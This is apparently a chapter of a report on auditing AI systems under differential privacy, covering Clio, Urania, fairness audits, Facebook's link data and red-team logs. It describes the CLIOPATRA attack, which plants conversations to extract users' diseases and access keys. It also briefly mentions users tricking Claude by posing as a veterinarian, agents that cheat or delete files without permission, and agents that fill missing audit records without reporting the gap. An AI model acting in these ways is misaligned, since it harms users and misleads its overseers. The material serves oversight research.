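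The categories that Anthropic altered or removed because they described ways around its safeguards were larger than average in all three studies. In the Stanford study, they made up 1.9 per cent of the open-ended categories but held 4.3 per cent of the conversations. Anthropic told the researchers which categories it had changed and why. Someone auditing the safeguards would still want those categories most, but no privacy technique would release them, because Anthropic withheld them to prevent misuse.

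Clio's descriptions can also exaggerate problems. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, the model will report a fault even where there was none, so the results will overstate how often things go wrong. The instructions for naming clusters add to this by slightly favouring names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic advises researchers to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to first use a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations.

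Outsiders are unlikely to catch such errors, because nobody can read the conversations behind a cluster. The three groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but Anthropic reports that some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic dropped one question from the Oxford results because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

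### Private facts that survive the summaries

The Imperial College team worked only from published results. *CLIOPATRA* tested what happens when an attacker can also plant conversations among those that Clio analyses. The test used a locally built copy of Clio and mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn which disease the target had mentioned.

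With Claude models running the pipeline on 1,000 conversations, the attacker named the right disease for 39 per cent of targets, compared with 22 per cent for an educated guess from the known facts. The attacker could also tell when the attack had worked. When it answered only if a cluster description revealed a disease, it gave answers for 17 per cent of targets, all of them correct. Larger samples protected targets better. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked on only 2 per cent of targets, again without an error.

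Several layers of protection did less than their designers intended. Before any attack, the small Claude model left the disease in 49 per cent of its summaries and the gender in 53 per cent. Neither detail identifies anyone on its own, so including them may not have violated the model's instructions. The automated privacy check flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attacker extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them the top score. In a separate test on invented programming conversations, the attacker recovered secret access keys in 56 per cent of cases.

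These rates overstate the risk to a typical Claude user because Anthropic draws samples of 250,000 from a much larger volume of traffic, announces the dates only afterwards, and has staff review every cluster before release. But a rate of 2 per cent is still serious for the people concerned, and the tests show that an automated checker that is 98 per cent accurate on accidental leaks can miss every deliberate one.

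### How Urania works

Tamkin and colleagues had considered differential privacy and judged it hard to apply to a system that produces rich descriptions in ordinary language. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way to do it at Google by making sure that the model writing the descriptions never sees the conversations. Urania works as follows:

1. A model summarises each conversation, and Urania converts the summary into an embedding, much as Clio does.
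2. A differentially private version of k-means produces a set of cluster centres. Urania assigns each conversation to its nearest centre and keeps the assignments internal.
3. Urania adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster and skips any cluster whose noised size is below a cut-off.
4. In each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversation summaries and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200.
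5. Urania counts how often the model picked each keyword, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest results.
6. Another model writes a title and description from those keywords alone.

The last step is post-processing, so it uses no privacy budget. The limit of five keywords in step 4 caps how much any one conversation can affect the results. If a user's message tricks the model into misbehaving, the model can at worst choose five bad keywords for that conversation from a list that is already fixed, so it can't copy out a name or an access key.

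If this step uses ε = 1, the noise on each keyword count has a standard deviation of about 7, because one conversation can change five counts. Roughly one in 200 unused keywords would get a noised count of 23 or more by chance. A keyword that describes three dangerous conversations in a cluster is therefore unlikely to stand out.

The noise can also create false topics. If a cluster with no conversations passes the size cut-off by chance, Urania gives it random keywords, and the model writes a description of them.

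### Adding up the budget

The privacy loss of the whole system is the sum of three parts,

ε = ε(centres) + ε(sizes) + ε(keywords).

The number of clusters does not add to this total, because each conversation belongs to only one.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used ε = 1 for the sizes and another ε = 1 to build the keyword list. Their settings, labeled from "very low" to "high" privacy, differ only in the other two parts and have total ε values of 17, 14, 8 and 5. Even at the "high" setting, one conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 150, well outside the range that Near and Darais describe as strong.

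### Deciding which words may appear

The keyword list needs its own protection, since a rare word on the list would reveal that somebody had typed that word. **Private partition selection** is the standard way to decide which categories a data holder may publish when the categories themselves come from private data. The cut-off of 16 for newly discovered failure types in the example of a million test runs was a simple case of this method.

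In one version of Urania, a model first suggests three to five keywords for each conversation. The system counts how many conversations produced each keyword and adds Laplace noise, rounded to whole numbers and confined to the range from −τ to τ. It keeps a keyword only if the noised count is greater than τ. A keyword from a single conversation can pass only if the noise takes its largest possible value, and τ is chosen to make that sufficiently unlikely:

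τ = (1/ε′) × ln[(e^ε′ + 2δ′ − 1) / ((e^ε′ + 1) × δ′)], rounded up.

ε′ and δ′ are this step's privacy budget, ε and δ, divided by the number of keywords each conversation may contribute. With five keywords, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the cut-off is 55. A keyword that appears in 56 conversations passes slightly more than half the time, one that appears in 40 passes about 2 per cent of the time, and one that appears in 20 passes about once in 2,400 runs.

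Several thousand keywords survived this step in the experiments. A model then reduced them to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative words. If a term for a new way of defeating safeguards appeared in 100 of a million conversations, it would probably survive the first step but not the second. Liu and colleagues shortened the list so that it would lose less usefulness to the noise, not to protect privacy.

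Urania also tests a list taken from WildChat, which uses none of the privacy budget because WildChat is already public. An auditor could write the list instead, which would use no budget either but would cover only known kinds of failure.

### How topics vanish while the average holds up

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They measured what share of the topics in summaries from a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. They also showed a language model some of the conversations with a summary from each system and asked which summary was better.

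| Total ε | ε for centres | ε for keywords | Share of topics covered | Mean similarity to non-private summaries | Judge preferred Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | – | – | 0.907 | 0.759 | – |
| 17 | 10 | 5 | 0.723 | 0.750 | 62% |
| 14 | 8 | 4 | 0.461 | 0.749 | 65% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.271 | 0.748 | 69% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.078 | 0.774 | 64% |

Topic coverage fell sharply as the privacy budget shrank, and the number of clusters dropped from about 3,700 to 300. The judge still preferred Urania's summaries, and their similarity to the non-private summaries barely changed. With other keyword lists at ε(centres) = 8, the judge preferred Urania's summaries up to 70 per cent of the time.

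These results are compatible because the measures give different weight to small topics. Topic coverage counts every topic equally, but the judge rated randomly chosen conversations, most of which come from large topics. Suppose 20 large topics contain 90,000 conversations in total, and 200 small topics contain 50 each. If every small topic is missing from the summaries, coverage falls to 9 per cent, but nine out of ten sampled conversations still have a suitable summary.

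The similarity score measures how close each of Urania's summaries is to the nearest non-private summary, so it doesn't account for topics missing from Urania's summaries. That helps explain how the score could be highest at the tightest privacy budget, when only 300 clusters were left.

The judge's preference is weak evidence of quality. When Liu and colleagues had a model score each summary separately from 1 to 5, both the private and non-private summaries averaged below 1.4. In one of their examples, a user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The non-private summary was "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a word like "Russian" may be missing from the keyword list, and they suspect that human judges would be more sensitive to the loss of detail than the model was.

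The Urania paper attributes much of the lost coverage to the private clustering. With a smaller privacy budget, the algorithm finds fewer usable centres, and some are so badly placed that no conversation is assigned to them. The first tightening of the budget removed only 11 per cent of the clusters but 36 per cent of the topic coverage, which suggests that some kinds of conversation lose more coverage than others, though the experiment couldn't show which.

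When a topic loses its own cluster, its conversations stay in the data, and Urania assigns them to the nearest remaining cluster centre, where more common keywords outnumber theirs. If 50 people asked for help with a new type of fraud, an auditor might see only a slightly larger cluster about business correspondence.

A better keyword list recovered some of the loss. At a total ε of 14, coverage ranged from 0.446 to 0.589 depending on how the team built the list. Researchers proposed at least two more differentially private methods for the same task in 2026, *CALLIOPE* and *SHIP*. The full title of *CALLIOPE* includes the phrase "without embeddings", which suggests that the method avoids the clustering of embeddings that Liu and colleagues found so damaging.

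### A study of 2.1 million image conversations

In November 2026 Google published a study that applied Urania to its own users' conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people made or edited pictures with Gemini's Nano Banana models. Nobody on the team looked at a picture or an individual prompt. The team obtained about 830 clusters in five categories, with titles such as "Refining Room and Floor Plan Layouts", and measured how often people asked for things like different lighting or the removal of an object.

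The total privacy budget was at most ε = 0.04, with one conversation as the privacy unit and δ = 0. That is over a hundred times stricter than the strictest setting in Urania's original tests, where most topics disappeared.

The study couldn't have kept so much detail at this budget by adding noise alone. The noise on even a single count would have a standard deviation of 35, as calculated for the million test runs. Dividing the budget among 21 features would raise that to about 740 for each, far too much for a cluster of 50.

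Sampling probably made the difference. Tucker-Ray and colleagues included each conversation at random, which strengthens the privacy guarantee. They do not give the sampling rate but say the sample is a small fraction of all use. If the rate was 1 in 1,000, the analysis of the sample could use ε = 3.7 and still meet the overall limit of 0.04. At 1 in 10,000, it could use ε = 6.

As an additional protection, the team dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, a type of misuse would need to appear in about 50,000 conversations in three months to reach that minimum.

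When the authors compared the length and vocabulary of prompts across the five categories, they found that the noise made it "impossible to make precise comparative statements". They treat their results in general as showing directions and rough rankings. The tables of countries call for the same caution. In these, Pakistan and the United States have the highest share of meme requests at 0.7 per cent, just ahead of the Philippines at 0.6 per cent.

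The study wasn't designed to find misuse, and its methods would have hidden most of it. The team removed conversations that fitted none of their five categories. Among the recreational clusters, they kept only those that matched trends they already knew from the press and social media. Urania also analyzed only the text. The paper gives the example of someone who uploads two photographs and types "make this look like this", which reveals very little about what they wanted. Someone making a humiliating picture of a colleague could type the same words.

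Google's results therefore show that strong differential privacy can be used to describe common uses of a very popular product. They don't settle whether Urania could help a safety auditor, because the study measured only what people asked for, and an auditor would also want to know what the model produced.

### What a guarantee adds and what a threshold keeps

The main argument for Urania is that its protection doesn't depend on a model following instructions. Clio's privacy depends on several models leaving out private details, and Liu and colleagues note that a prompt that works with one version of a model may fail with the next. Anthropic would have to test the whole system again after each change. Urania's guarantee stays the same whichever model processes the conversations, although a worse model will produce worse summaries.

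The first experimental evidence for this advantage was weak. Liu and colleagues ran both systems on sets of 100 invented conversations. Half the sets included a conversation about a sensitive medical matter, which the researchers tried to detect from the summaries. They measured success as the chance of ranking a set with the sensitive conversation above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Urania scored 0.53 and the simplified Clio scored 0.58. With 200 runs, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

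*CLIOPATRA* provides a more demanding test. Against Clio, the version of the attack that answers only when it finds a disease was right every time. Against Urania at ε = 25, it was right 15 to 51 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Urania sometimes put a random disease in the description of a cluster where nobody had mentioned one, so the attacker could no longer trust the descriptions. At ε = 50, the attack was right 58 to 100 per cent of the time. The noise at ε = 25 protected against this attack better than the formal definition promises, since it guarantees almost no protection at that level.

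An auditor faces the same uncertainty as the attacker. If "self-harm" appears in the description of a small cluster, the term may come from real conversations or only from noise, and the auditor cannot check which.

A minimum cluster size doesn't change the clusters that meet it. Suppose 60 people, in separate conversations, discover that Claude will give dangerous advice if they pose as a veterinarian. If the minimum is 50 and k-means groups those conversations in their own cluster, Clio can describe the trick in plain words and report the exact number of conversations. Urania could describe it only if its private clustering placed a centre nearby and its list of 200 keywords included suitable words. If only ten people had found the trick, neither system would show it.

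An auditor looking for moderately rare problems would therefore learn more from Clio, but the users in those clusters would have weaker privacy protection. Urania's approach might have had little effect on the broad shares that Anthropic's outside partners studied, because noise of a few dozen conversations is negligible among 250,000.

### One conversation or one person

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately, and heavy users may have hundreds. Each conversation has ε = 0.04, but by simple addition, someone with 300 image conversations in Google's study period would have a weaker guarantee of ε = 12.

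A single user could also get past the cut-offs. In the example with a threshold of 55, one person who mentions the same lawsuit in 80 conversations could put a keyword on the list. Clio handles this case better because it requires a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. One person's 80 conversations can't form a published cluster unless that person has many accounts.

Liu and colleagues describe protecting whole users as an open problem. If each person were limited to ten conversations and a total of ε = 5, each conversation would get ε = 0.5. Urania already lost 92 per cent of topics at ε = 5 per conversation. Google could offset some of the loss by sampling from its very large user base, as it did in the image study, but a smaller developer could not.

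The privacy unit also limits what an auditor can learn about the people behind a pattern. An auditor would interpret 50 attempts to defeat a safeguard differently if they came from one persistent attacker than if they came from 50 people who had found the same weakness. Google's image study kept no information about users, so it could not distinguish these cases.

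## Fairness audits and Facebook's link data: outsiders working from noised releases

The best evidence that auditors can work with noised data comes from fairness audits, in which an outsider checks whether an algorithm treats demographic groups differently. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated such audits on data with known answers. Simulated auditors using noised counts reached the right conclusion in most conditions, and did so more reliably than with several kinds of individual-level data.

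### Three kinds of access

Zaccour and colleagues built two models to audit. One predicts whether someone on parole will reoffend within three years, using records of 25,835 people released in the US state of Georgia. The other predicts which low-income New Yorkers have public health insurance, using 221,702 survey records. They trained each model on 70 per cent of its records and kept the rest for the audits, about 7,750 for the parole model and 66,500 for the insurance model.

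The simulated auditor looked for racial disparities with one of three kinds of access:

- A confusion matrix for each racial group. This is a table of four counts, showing how often the model correctly or wrongly predicted yes and how often it correctly or wrongly predicted no.
- Individual records, with the model's predictions or permission to query the model.
- Individual records without predictions. The auditor knows what type of model the organisation uses and trains a copy.

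Auditors have worked under all three conditions. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only confusion matrices when it investigated an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. Its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

For the parole model, the auditor compared how often the model made a given prediction for Black and white people. For the insurance model, the auditor averaged the racial gaps in the true positive and false positive rates. Both models had fairly small disparities, so the researchers also created versions with large ones. They then compared each audit's conclusion with the one from the complete, unnoised audit data, which gave four possible outcomes.

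| Outcome | Complete data | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reading | A disparity, or none | The same |
| False alarm (type 1 error) | No disparity | A disparity |
| Missed disparity (type 2 error) | A disparity | No disparity |
| Reversed disparity | A disparity against one group | A disparity against the other |

A reversed disparity is arguably the worst of these, since an organisation that acts on the finding will make the real problem larger.

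### How much noise a confusion matrix can take

The researchers added Laplace noise to every count in the matrices, with ε between 0.01 and 10. With more than 5,000 records, the auditor's conclusions were reliable down to about ε = 0.05, which is very strong privacy. With 1,000 records, reliable conclusions required an ε of about 0.5.

A rough calculation shows why. At ε = 0.05, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 28. To compare how many people in two groups received a given prediction, the auditor has to add two counts for each group and then take the difference, which raises the typical error to about 57 people. One of the parole model's true disparities was 7 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 people split evenly between two groups, that is 175 people, about three times the error. In a sample of 1,000, it is 35 people, which is too far below the error to detect reliably.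 Raising ε to 0.5 cuts the error to about 6 people, which makes the disparity detectable again.

"Reliable" here means that the auditor would seldom draw the wrong conclusion. The estimates themselves could still be imprecise. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, only 8 per cent of estimates for the high-disparity insurance model fell within the 95 per cent interval from the complete data. Sampling explains much of that, because without any noise the figure was only 20 per cent for samples of about 2,000. (The published table gives identical figures for 1,000 and 5,000 records in all the low-disparity cases, which looks like a copying mistake, so its finer detail deserves some caution.)

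Zaccour and colleagues recommend noised confusion matrices for routine public release, and want auditors to be told the sample size and the privacy budget. They write that such figures "should complement, rather than replace" fuller access, because a matrix can reveal a disparity but not its cause. They expect problems with narrow groups, such as older Black women in one county, because each count includes few people.

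### What went wrong with individual records

Individual records give an auditor more freedom, but they misled the simulated auditor in several ways that noise did not.

Small samples were the simplest problem. When the parole model's true disparity was 7 points against Black defendants, more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and 25 per cent of samples of 500 showed a disparity in the opposite direction. This error was much less likely with highly biased models.

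Missing features did more damage. An organisation may remove columns to protect privacy, or because it thinks the auditor doesn't need them. If the auditor then has to run the incomplete records through the model, the predictions change. The insurance audit became unreliable when only two or three of the least important features were missing, and the parole audit when five to seven were. In the high-disparity cases, missing features made the models look fairer than they were. An auditor can see that a sample is small, but often has no list of the model's inputs and so can't tell that a column is missing.

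Missing data also distorted the results when it affected one group more than another. When the researchers deleted values only from the disadvantaged group's records, fair models appeared biased and heavily biased models appeared somewhat less biased than they were.

Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble the real ones, performed worst. Of the four generators tested, PrivBayes comes with a differential privacy guarantee, and audits based on it found the groups equal whether the true disparity was small or large. The other three consistently preserved only part of the disparity. In the high-disparity cases, less than 1 per cent of the estimates from the generators in the published table fell within the correct interval. Synthetic test transcripts raise related problems.

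Training a copy of the model worked about as well as having the original model's predictions, provided the auditor had enough records for both training and testing. For the parole model, the auditor needed about 160 per cent more records. The simulated auditor also knew the model's exact type and settings, which an uncooperative organisation might not reveal.

The difference between noised counts and synthetic records matters to anyone negotiating access. Both can carry a differential privacy guarantee, and synthetic records seem to offer more because the auditor can run any analysis on them. But the data holder can tailor the noise in a confusion matrix to one known question, while a synthetic data generator can preserve only some of the many patterns in the data. In these tests, it did not preserve the one the auditor needed.

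### Paying for noise with a larger sample

Zaccour and colleagues took the number of records as given. An auditor who can choose it may be able to compensate for the noise. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022), in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too*, designed an audit of social media platforms on that basis. It has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads some content, such as a job advertisement, with separate lists of users whose race or gender the auditor knows.
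2. The platform runs its relevance estimator, the algorithm that predicts how likely each user is to engage with the content.
3. The platform counts how many users in each group received each score, adds Laplace noise to the counts and returns them.
4. The auditor compares the groups. For job advertisements, the comparison covers only people qualified for the job.

Let α be the largest difference the auditor will tolerate between two groups in the share of people who receive any particular score. With g groups, s possible scores and an accepted probability of error p, the number of qualified people needed in each group is

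(2/α²) × ln(2gs/p) without noise, and

(8/α²) × ln(3gs/p) with noise.

For two groups, 100 possible scores, α = 0.2 and p = 0.05, an audit needs 450 people without privacy and 1,879 with it, about four times as many. Imana and colleagues prove that a private audit never needs more than 6.34 times as many people, as long as ε is greater than α/2, which is 0.1 in this example.

The factor of four overstates how much larger the sample must be at ordinary privacy budgets. It arises because the proof splits the permitted error equally between sampling and noise, and halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the required sample. At ε = 1, noise takes up much less than half of the permitted error, so giving sampling a larger share would reduce the requirement to about 650 people.

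The tolerance in the example is a bigger concern than the noise. Suppose a platform spread men's scores evenly from 51 to 100 and women's from 1 to 50. Every score would go to 2 per cent of one group and nobody in the other. The platform would pass, because a gap of 2 points at each score is well within the tolerance of 20. Imana and colleagues also describe comparing the share of each group above a given score, which would reveal the difference. Noise would hardly affect that comparison, since the noise in a sum of 50 counts at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of only 10 people.

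Detecting small disparities requires large samples with or without privacy noise. Reducing the tolerance from 20 points to 2 raises the required sample to about 45,000 people per group without noise and 188,000 with it.

The proposal is a design and a proof, and the authors name a trial with a real platform as the next step. They leave open how to divide a privacy budget among repeated audits of the same volunteers. They had already argued in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) that platforms should replace improvised privacy measures with methods whose statistical effects an auditor can calculate. Differential privacy meets that standard because an auditor who knows ε can work out the necessary sample size in advance, which nobody can do when a platform rounds or suppresses figures by undisclosed rules.

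### Facebook's 38 million links

Outside researchers have also worked with a large noised release from a company whose conduct they were studying. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data on how people spread and read web links, so that academics could study misinformation and elections. Social Science One, an organisation led by the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, chose the researchers. King and Persily recall in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that they expected the data to take two months, but it took twenty.

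Much of the delay was over privacy. King and Persily had thought that aggregating the data by link, vetting researchers and monitoring their analyses would give enough protection. Facebook, which had recently paid a $5 billion fine, read European privacy law and its settlement with US regulators more strictly. Its lawyers could accept differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem".

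Researchers complained while they waited for the data. A smaller noised dataset arrived in 2019. It covered about 32 million links but, according to Social Science One, included only figures on public sharing. Social Science One's European advisory committee described the "light" dataset as extremely limited in scientific value. Francis (2020), in *Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up*, blamed the choice of privacy method. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that a donor complained Facebook had supplied too little data to complete the project.

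Facebook announced the full release in early 2020, with access for 60 academics (Nayak, 2020, *New privacy-protected Facebook data for independent research*). It covered more than 38 million links from January 2017 to July 2019 and counted views, clicks, shares and reactions. The tables divided these counts by month, country, age and gender, and in the United States also by political leaning (Messing, 2020, *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*). This produced more than 10 trillion numbers, or roughly 260,000 per link. For all but the most popular links, most of those numbers must have been zero before Facebook added noise.

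Nayak's announcement gave no value for ε and left the technical details to a codebook. The privacy unit was one action, such as one user's click on one link. In its *URL Shares FAQ*, Facebook promises users plausible deniability about any such action, but only "a degree of" protection for all of a user's actions together. Researchers studying manipulation would want to find an account that shared the same link hundreds of times, but the tables counted a repeated action only once, so that account looked the same as one that shared the link once.

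### A cut-off that quadrupled fake news

Facebook included only links that users had shared publicly about 100 times or more, which inflated fake news's share of clicks in the dataset. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in *Addendum to: Research note: Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the dataset with a representative panel of internet users run by the research company Nielsen. In December 2018, fake news made up 2.5 per cent of the panel's clicks from Facebook, compared with 10 per cent in the Facebook dataset as first released.

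Links to fake news are more likely to be shared publicly than other links people view, so a larger share of them passed the cut-off. When the researchers applied the same cut-off to the Nielsen panel, its figure rose from 2.5 to 7 per cent. An analyst who took the dataset to represent all of Facebook would have overstated the problem several times over. A larger sample would not have corrected this, because the missing links differed systematically from those included.

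King and Persily had warned of this when they released the data. They describe noise as measurement error and censoring as selection bias, and statisticians can correct measurement error of a known size far more easily than selection bias. For a safety auditor, a minimum-size rule could exaggerate a misuse that spreads by copying and conceal one in which every user writes a different prompt.

### Correcting for known noise

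Noise also biases some results, even though it averages out to zero. Evans and King (2022) explain in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that it can weaken or exaggerate relationships, reverse their signs and produce wrong margins of error.

The simplest case involves one noised variable. Suppose an analyst wants to know how strongly clicks on a link predict later shares, and the true relationship has slope β. If the true click counts have variance V and the noise has variance S², the slope in the noised data will on average be

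β × V / (V + S²).

The noise scatters the points sideways and flattens the line, but the analyst can correct the slope. The variance of the published counts is V + S², where V is the variance of the true counts and S² is the variance of the noise. The analyst can measure the total and subtract S², which the holder has disclosed, to get V. Multiplying the slope by (V + S²)/V then corrects it. If the published counts have a variance of 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 60, V is 6,400, so the slope will look 36 per cent too small and must be multiplied by 1.56.

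When an analysis includes several variables, noise in one can flip the sign of another's estimated effect. For example, clicks might strongly increase sharing, a link's age might slightly reduce it, and older links might have more clicks. If only the clicks are noisy, the estimated effect of age will include part of the effect of clicks, and age may appear to increase sharing. The correction works the same way, by subtracting the known noise variances from a table of how all the variables vary together.

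Evans and King released their method as free software, and Facebook adapted it for its own tools. The method removes the bias but not the uncertainty, so the corrected results have wider margins of error. King and Persily compare the outcome to having a large sample in place of the whole dataset. The comparison is fair for a trend across millions of links. But for one link that 30 people clicked, the corrected estimate is still just the noised number, because the correction relies on averaging over many links.

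### The missing half of American users

On 10 September 2021 Facebook announced an error in its US data, which had accidentally left out every user with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. Gary King said dozens of papers had relied on the data since February 2020, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk. In Allen and colleagues' result, the correction lowered the fake-news share of clicks in the dataset from 10 to 7 per cent. The error had therefore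 made Facebook look worse, which suggests that it was not deliberate, although one researcher apparently worried that Facebook was undermining the research on purpose.

The error probably lasted nineteen months mainly because outsiders had no second source of figures to check against, not because of the noise. For a popular link, leaving out half of the American audience changes the count far more than any plausible noise would. Giglietto found the problem soon after Facebook published a second source.

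Noise does, however, remove some ordinary checks. Age-group counts that don't add up to the total, or a negative number of clicks, would reveal an error in an exact table, but both are normal in a noised one. Small spot checks fail too. Suppose the owner of a local news site knows from the site's logs that 60 Americans arrived from Facebook, and the noise on the published count has a standard deviation of 40. If Facebook has lost half of the clicks, the loss lowers the published count by 30, which the owner would reasonably attribute to noise. If the site had 10,000 such visitors, the count would fall by 5,000 and the owner would notice at once.

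Several known imperfections in a release also give researchers innocent explanations for a discrepancy. Before the announcement, Allen and colleagues had already seen that the dataset gave 10 per cent where their imitation of the cut-off gave 7. One possible explanation was the difference between mobile and desktop use. The gap disappeared after Facebook corrected the data.

Imana and colleagues assume that the platform runs the audit truthfully, and they cite the embarrassment over this dataset as a reason for companies to avoid mistakes. Their design offers a better safeguard, although they do not present it as one. The auditor supplies the list of users, so the noised counts should add up to roughly the length of the list. With 1,879 people, 100 possible scores and ε = 1, the total should be within about 30 of 1,879. If the platform dropped half of the users, the total would be about 940.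 This check would not detect false scores, and it would require the platform to match every name to an account. But it would have caught the kind of error that Facebook made, and an auditor of an AI system could do the same by supplying the test prompts and counting the results.

### Questions that resemble a group disparity

A fairness audit suits noised data because the auditor knows the question and the groups beforehand, and because every record contributes to the answer. Several safety questions have the same form, such as whether a safeguard blocks harmless questions more often in one language than in another, or whether a new model cheats less than the old one.

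Such a comparison is more reliable under noise when more cases separate the two groups. If the privacy unit is one record and the auditor compares two noised counts, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 2 at ε = 1 and 40 at ε = 0.05, whatever the data describe. The examples below are invented.

| Question | Difference in cases | At ε = 1 | At ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a safeguard block more harmless questions in Hindi than in English? (12 against 9 per cent of 10,000 each) | 300 | Clear | Clear |
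| Does one agent cheat more than another? (8 against 1 per cent of 1,000 runs each) | 70 | Clear | Doubtful |
| Does a rare failure affect one group of users twice as often? (10 against 5 in 50,000 runs each) | 5 | Doubtful | Hidden |

Zaccour and colleagues' good results with a budget of ε = 0.05 therefore don't show that the same budget would work for rare failures, even in a much larger dataset. The difference in the last row could be due to chance alone, so an auditor would need more runs whether or not the holder added noise.

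Auditors also have questions that comparing counts can't answer. They may want to know whether a model has ever helped someone plan a poisoning, how an attacker got past a safeguard, or what an agent was trying to do when it deleted a file. A single record could answer each of these questions, but a confusion matrix doesn't include individual records.

Safety audits also lack the independent record of the truth that the parole study had. Court and police records show whether someone was arrested again within three years of that person's release. Whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous is a matter of judgement, and the developer's own grading program often makes that judgement. An auditor who receives only noised counts has to accept the program's grades. If the program makes the same mistakes as the safeguard, the matrix will make the safeguard look accurate in every language.

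## Red-team transcripts and evaluation logs

The surest way to check a program that grades AI tests is to read the evaluation logs and red-team transcripts it graded. One of these records can prove far more than one point in a location trace. If a developer states that its agent never deletes files without permission, one confirmed log of the agent doing so disproves the claim, whereas a single taxi ride is little evidence about a city's traffic.

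Differential privacy is designed to prevent anyone from proving that a particular log exists. At ε = 1, an auditor who starts out 50 per cent sure that an incriminating log exists can become at most 73 per cent sure. An auditor can still refute a claim that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, because that requires a count of failures, and a large enough count is still detectable after noise is added.

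### What an auditor does with a transcript

An auditor has to confirm that a reported failure happened before relying on it. If the report is that a model deleted a file without permission, the log should show that the command ran and that nobody had given permission earlier in the session.

Auditors also need to check the score. A guide for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, covers automated tests graded by a program, often a language model. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) used such a grader in *FinancialAuditBench*, which gave AI agents routine financial auditing tasks and scored about ten items in each finished spreadsheet. Their software coloured every graded cell and attached the grader's reasoning, so accountants could see where the scoring rules were unfair and correct them. The researchers also warn that a passing spreadsheet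 may contain errors in cells the grader never checked. An auditor with only the pass rate could not find the unfair rules or the missed errors.

People disagree about whether a failure matters, and sometimes about whether one occurred. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attempts to make Anthropic's models misbehave and had three reviewers rate how well the attack succeeded in each of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point ratings to yes or no, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. A count of successful attacks therefore depends heavily on who rates them, but an auditor who has the transcripts can rate them again.

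To reproduce a failure, an auditor needs the exact prompt, files and settings, and often several attempts. Huang and colleagues ran 45 tasks eight times each on 11 models. Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44 per cent of the tasks and at least one attempt on 87 per cent, so its result varied between attempts on about four tasks in ten. Settings also had a large effect, with GPT-6 Astra passing 24 per cent of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 71 per cent at its highest.

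The steps before a failure often reveal its cause. When accountants compared the agents' spreadsheets with reference answers, they found four recurring types of error. In one, agents accepted a client's own report of payments as evidence instead of checking the bank statement. In another, agents that lacked the records a procedure required filled it in with whatever information they had and did not report that they could not complete it. Both errors can turn a pass into a fail, but the second would worry a safety auditor more because it conceals a gap in the evidence.

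### Whom the noise would protect

Huang and colleagues released all 3,960 logs from their main experiment. They did not need to add noise, because the companies in the tests are invented and the agents are programs, so the logs record no private person's behaviour. The same is true of many agent tests, where noise would protect nobody and would deprive the auditor of evidence. A developer that offers only noised results from such tests should be able to say whose privacy it is protecting.

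Other logs do involve people, since a developer may replay users' old conversations through a new model or test an agent on a customer's files. Red-teamers are the clearest case, and some contribute far more than others. In Ganguli and colleagues' data, about 50 of the 324 paid workers produced roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, an average of about 620 each.

Protecting all of a person's transcripts together requires a lot of noise with data like this. Suppose Anthropic had capped each worker at 620 transcripts and published noised counts with ε = 1. The noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 880. The workers rated about 13,600 attacks, or 35 per cent of the total, as successful, so that count would be off by about 6 per cent. But the researchers also found a cluster of 916 attacks that tried to extract personal information, and noise of this size would hide it.

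A cap of 20 transcripts per worker would reduce the noise to 28 but would discard at least 83 per cent of the data. If the cuts were spread evenly, about 150 of the 916 attacks would remain, enough to stand out from the noise. A cluster of 100 attacks would shrink to about 17, and the noise would hide it.

Unequal contributions also affect how an auditor should interpret the counts. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers reused the same template repeatedly because the platform paid them for each set of conversations they completed. A thousand templated attacks contain much less information than a thousand distinct ones, but both appear as a thousand in a table.

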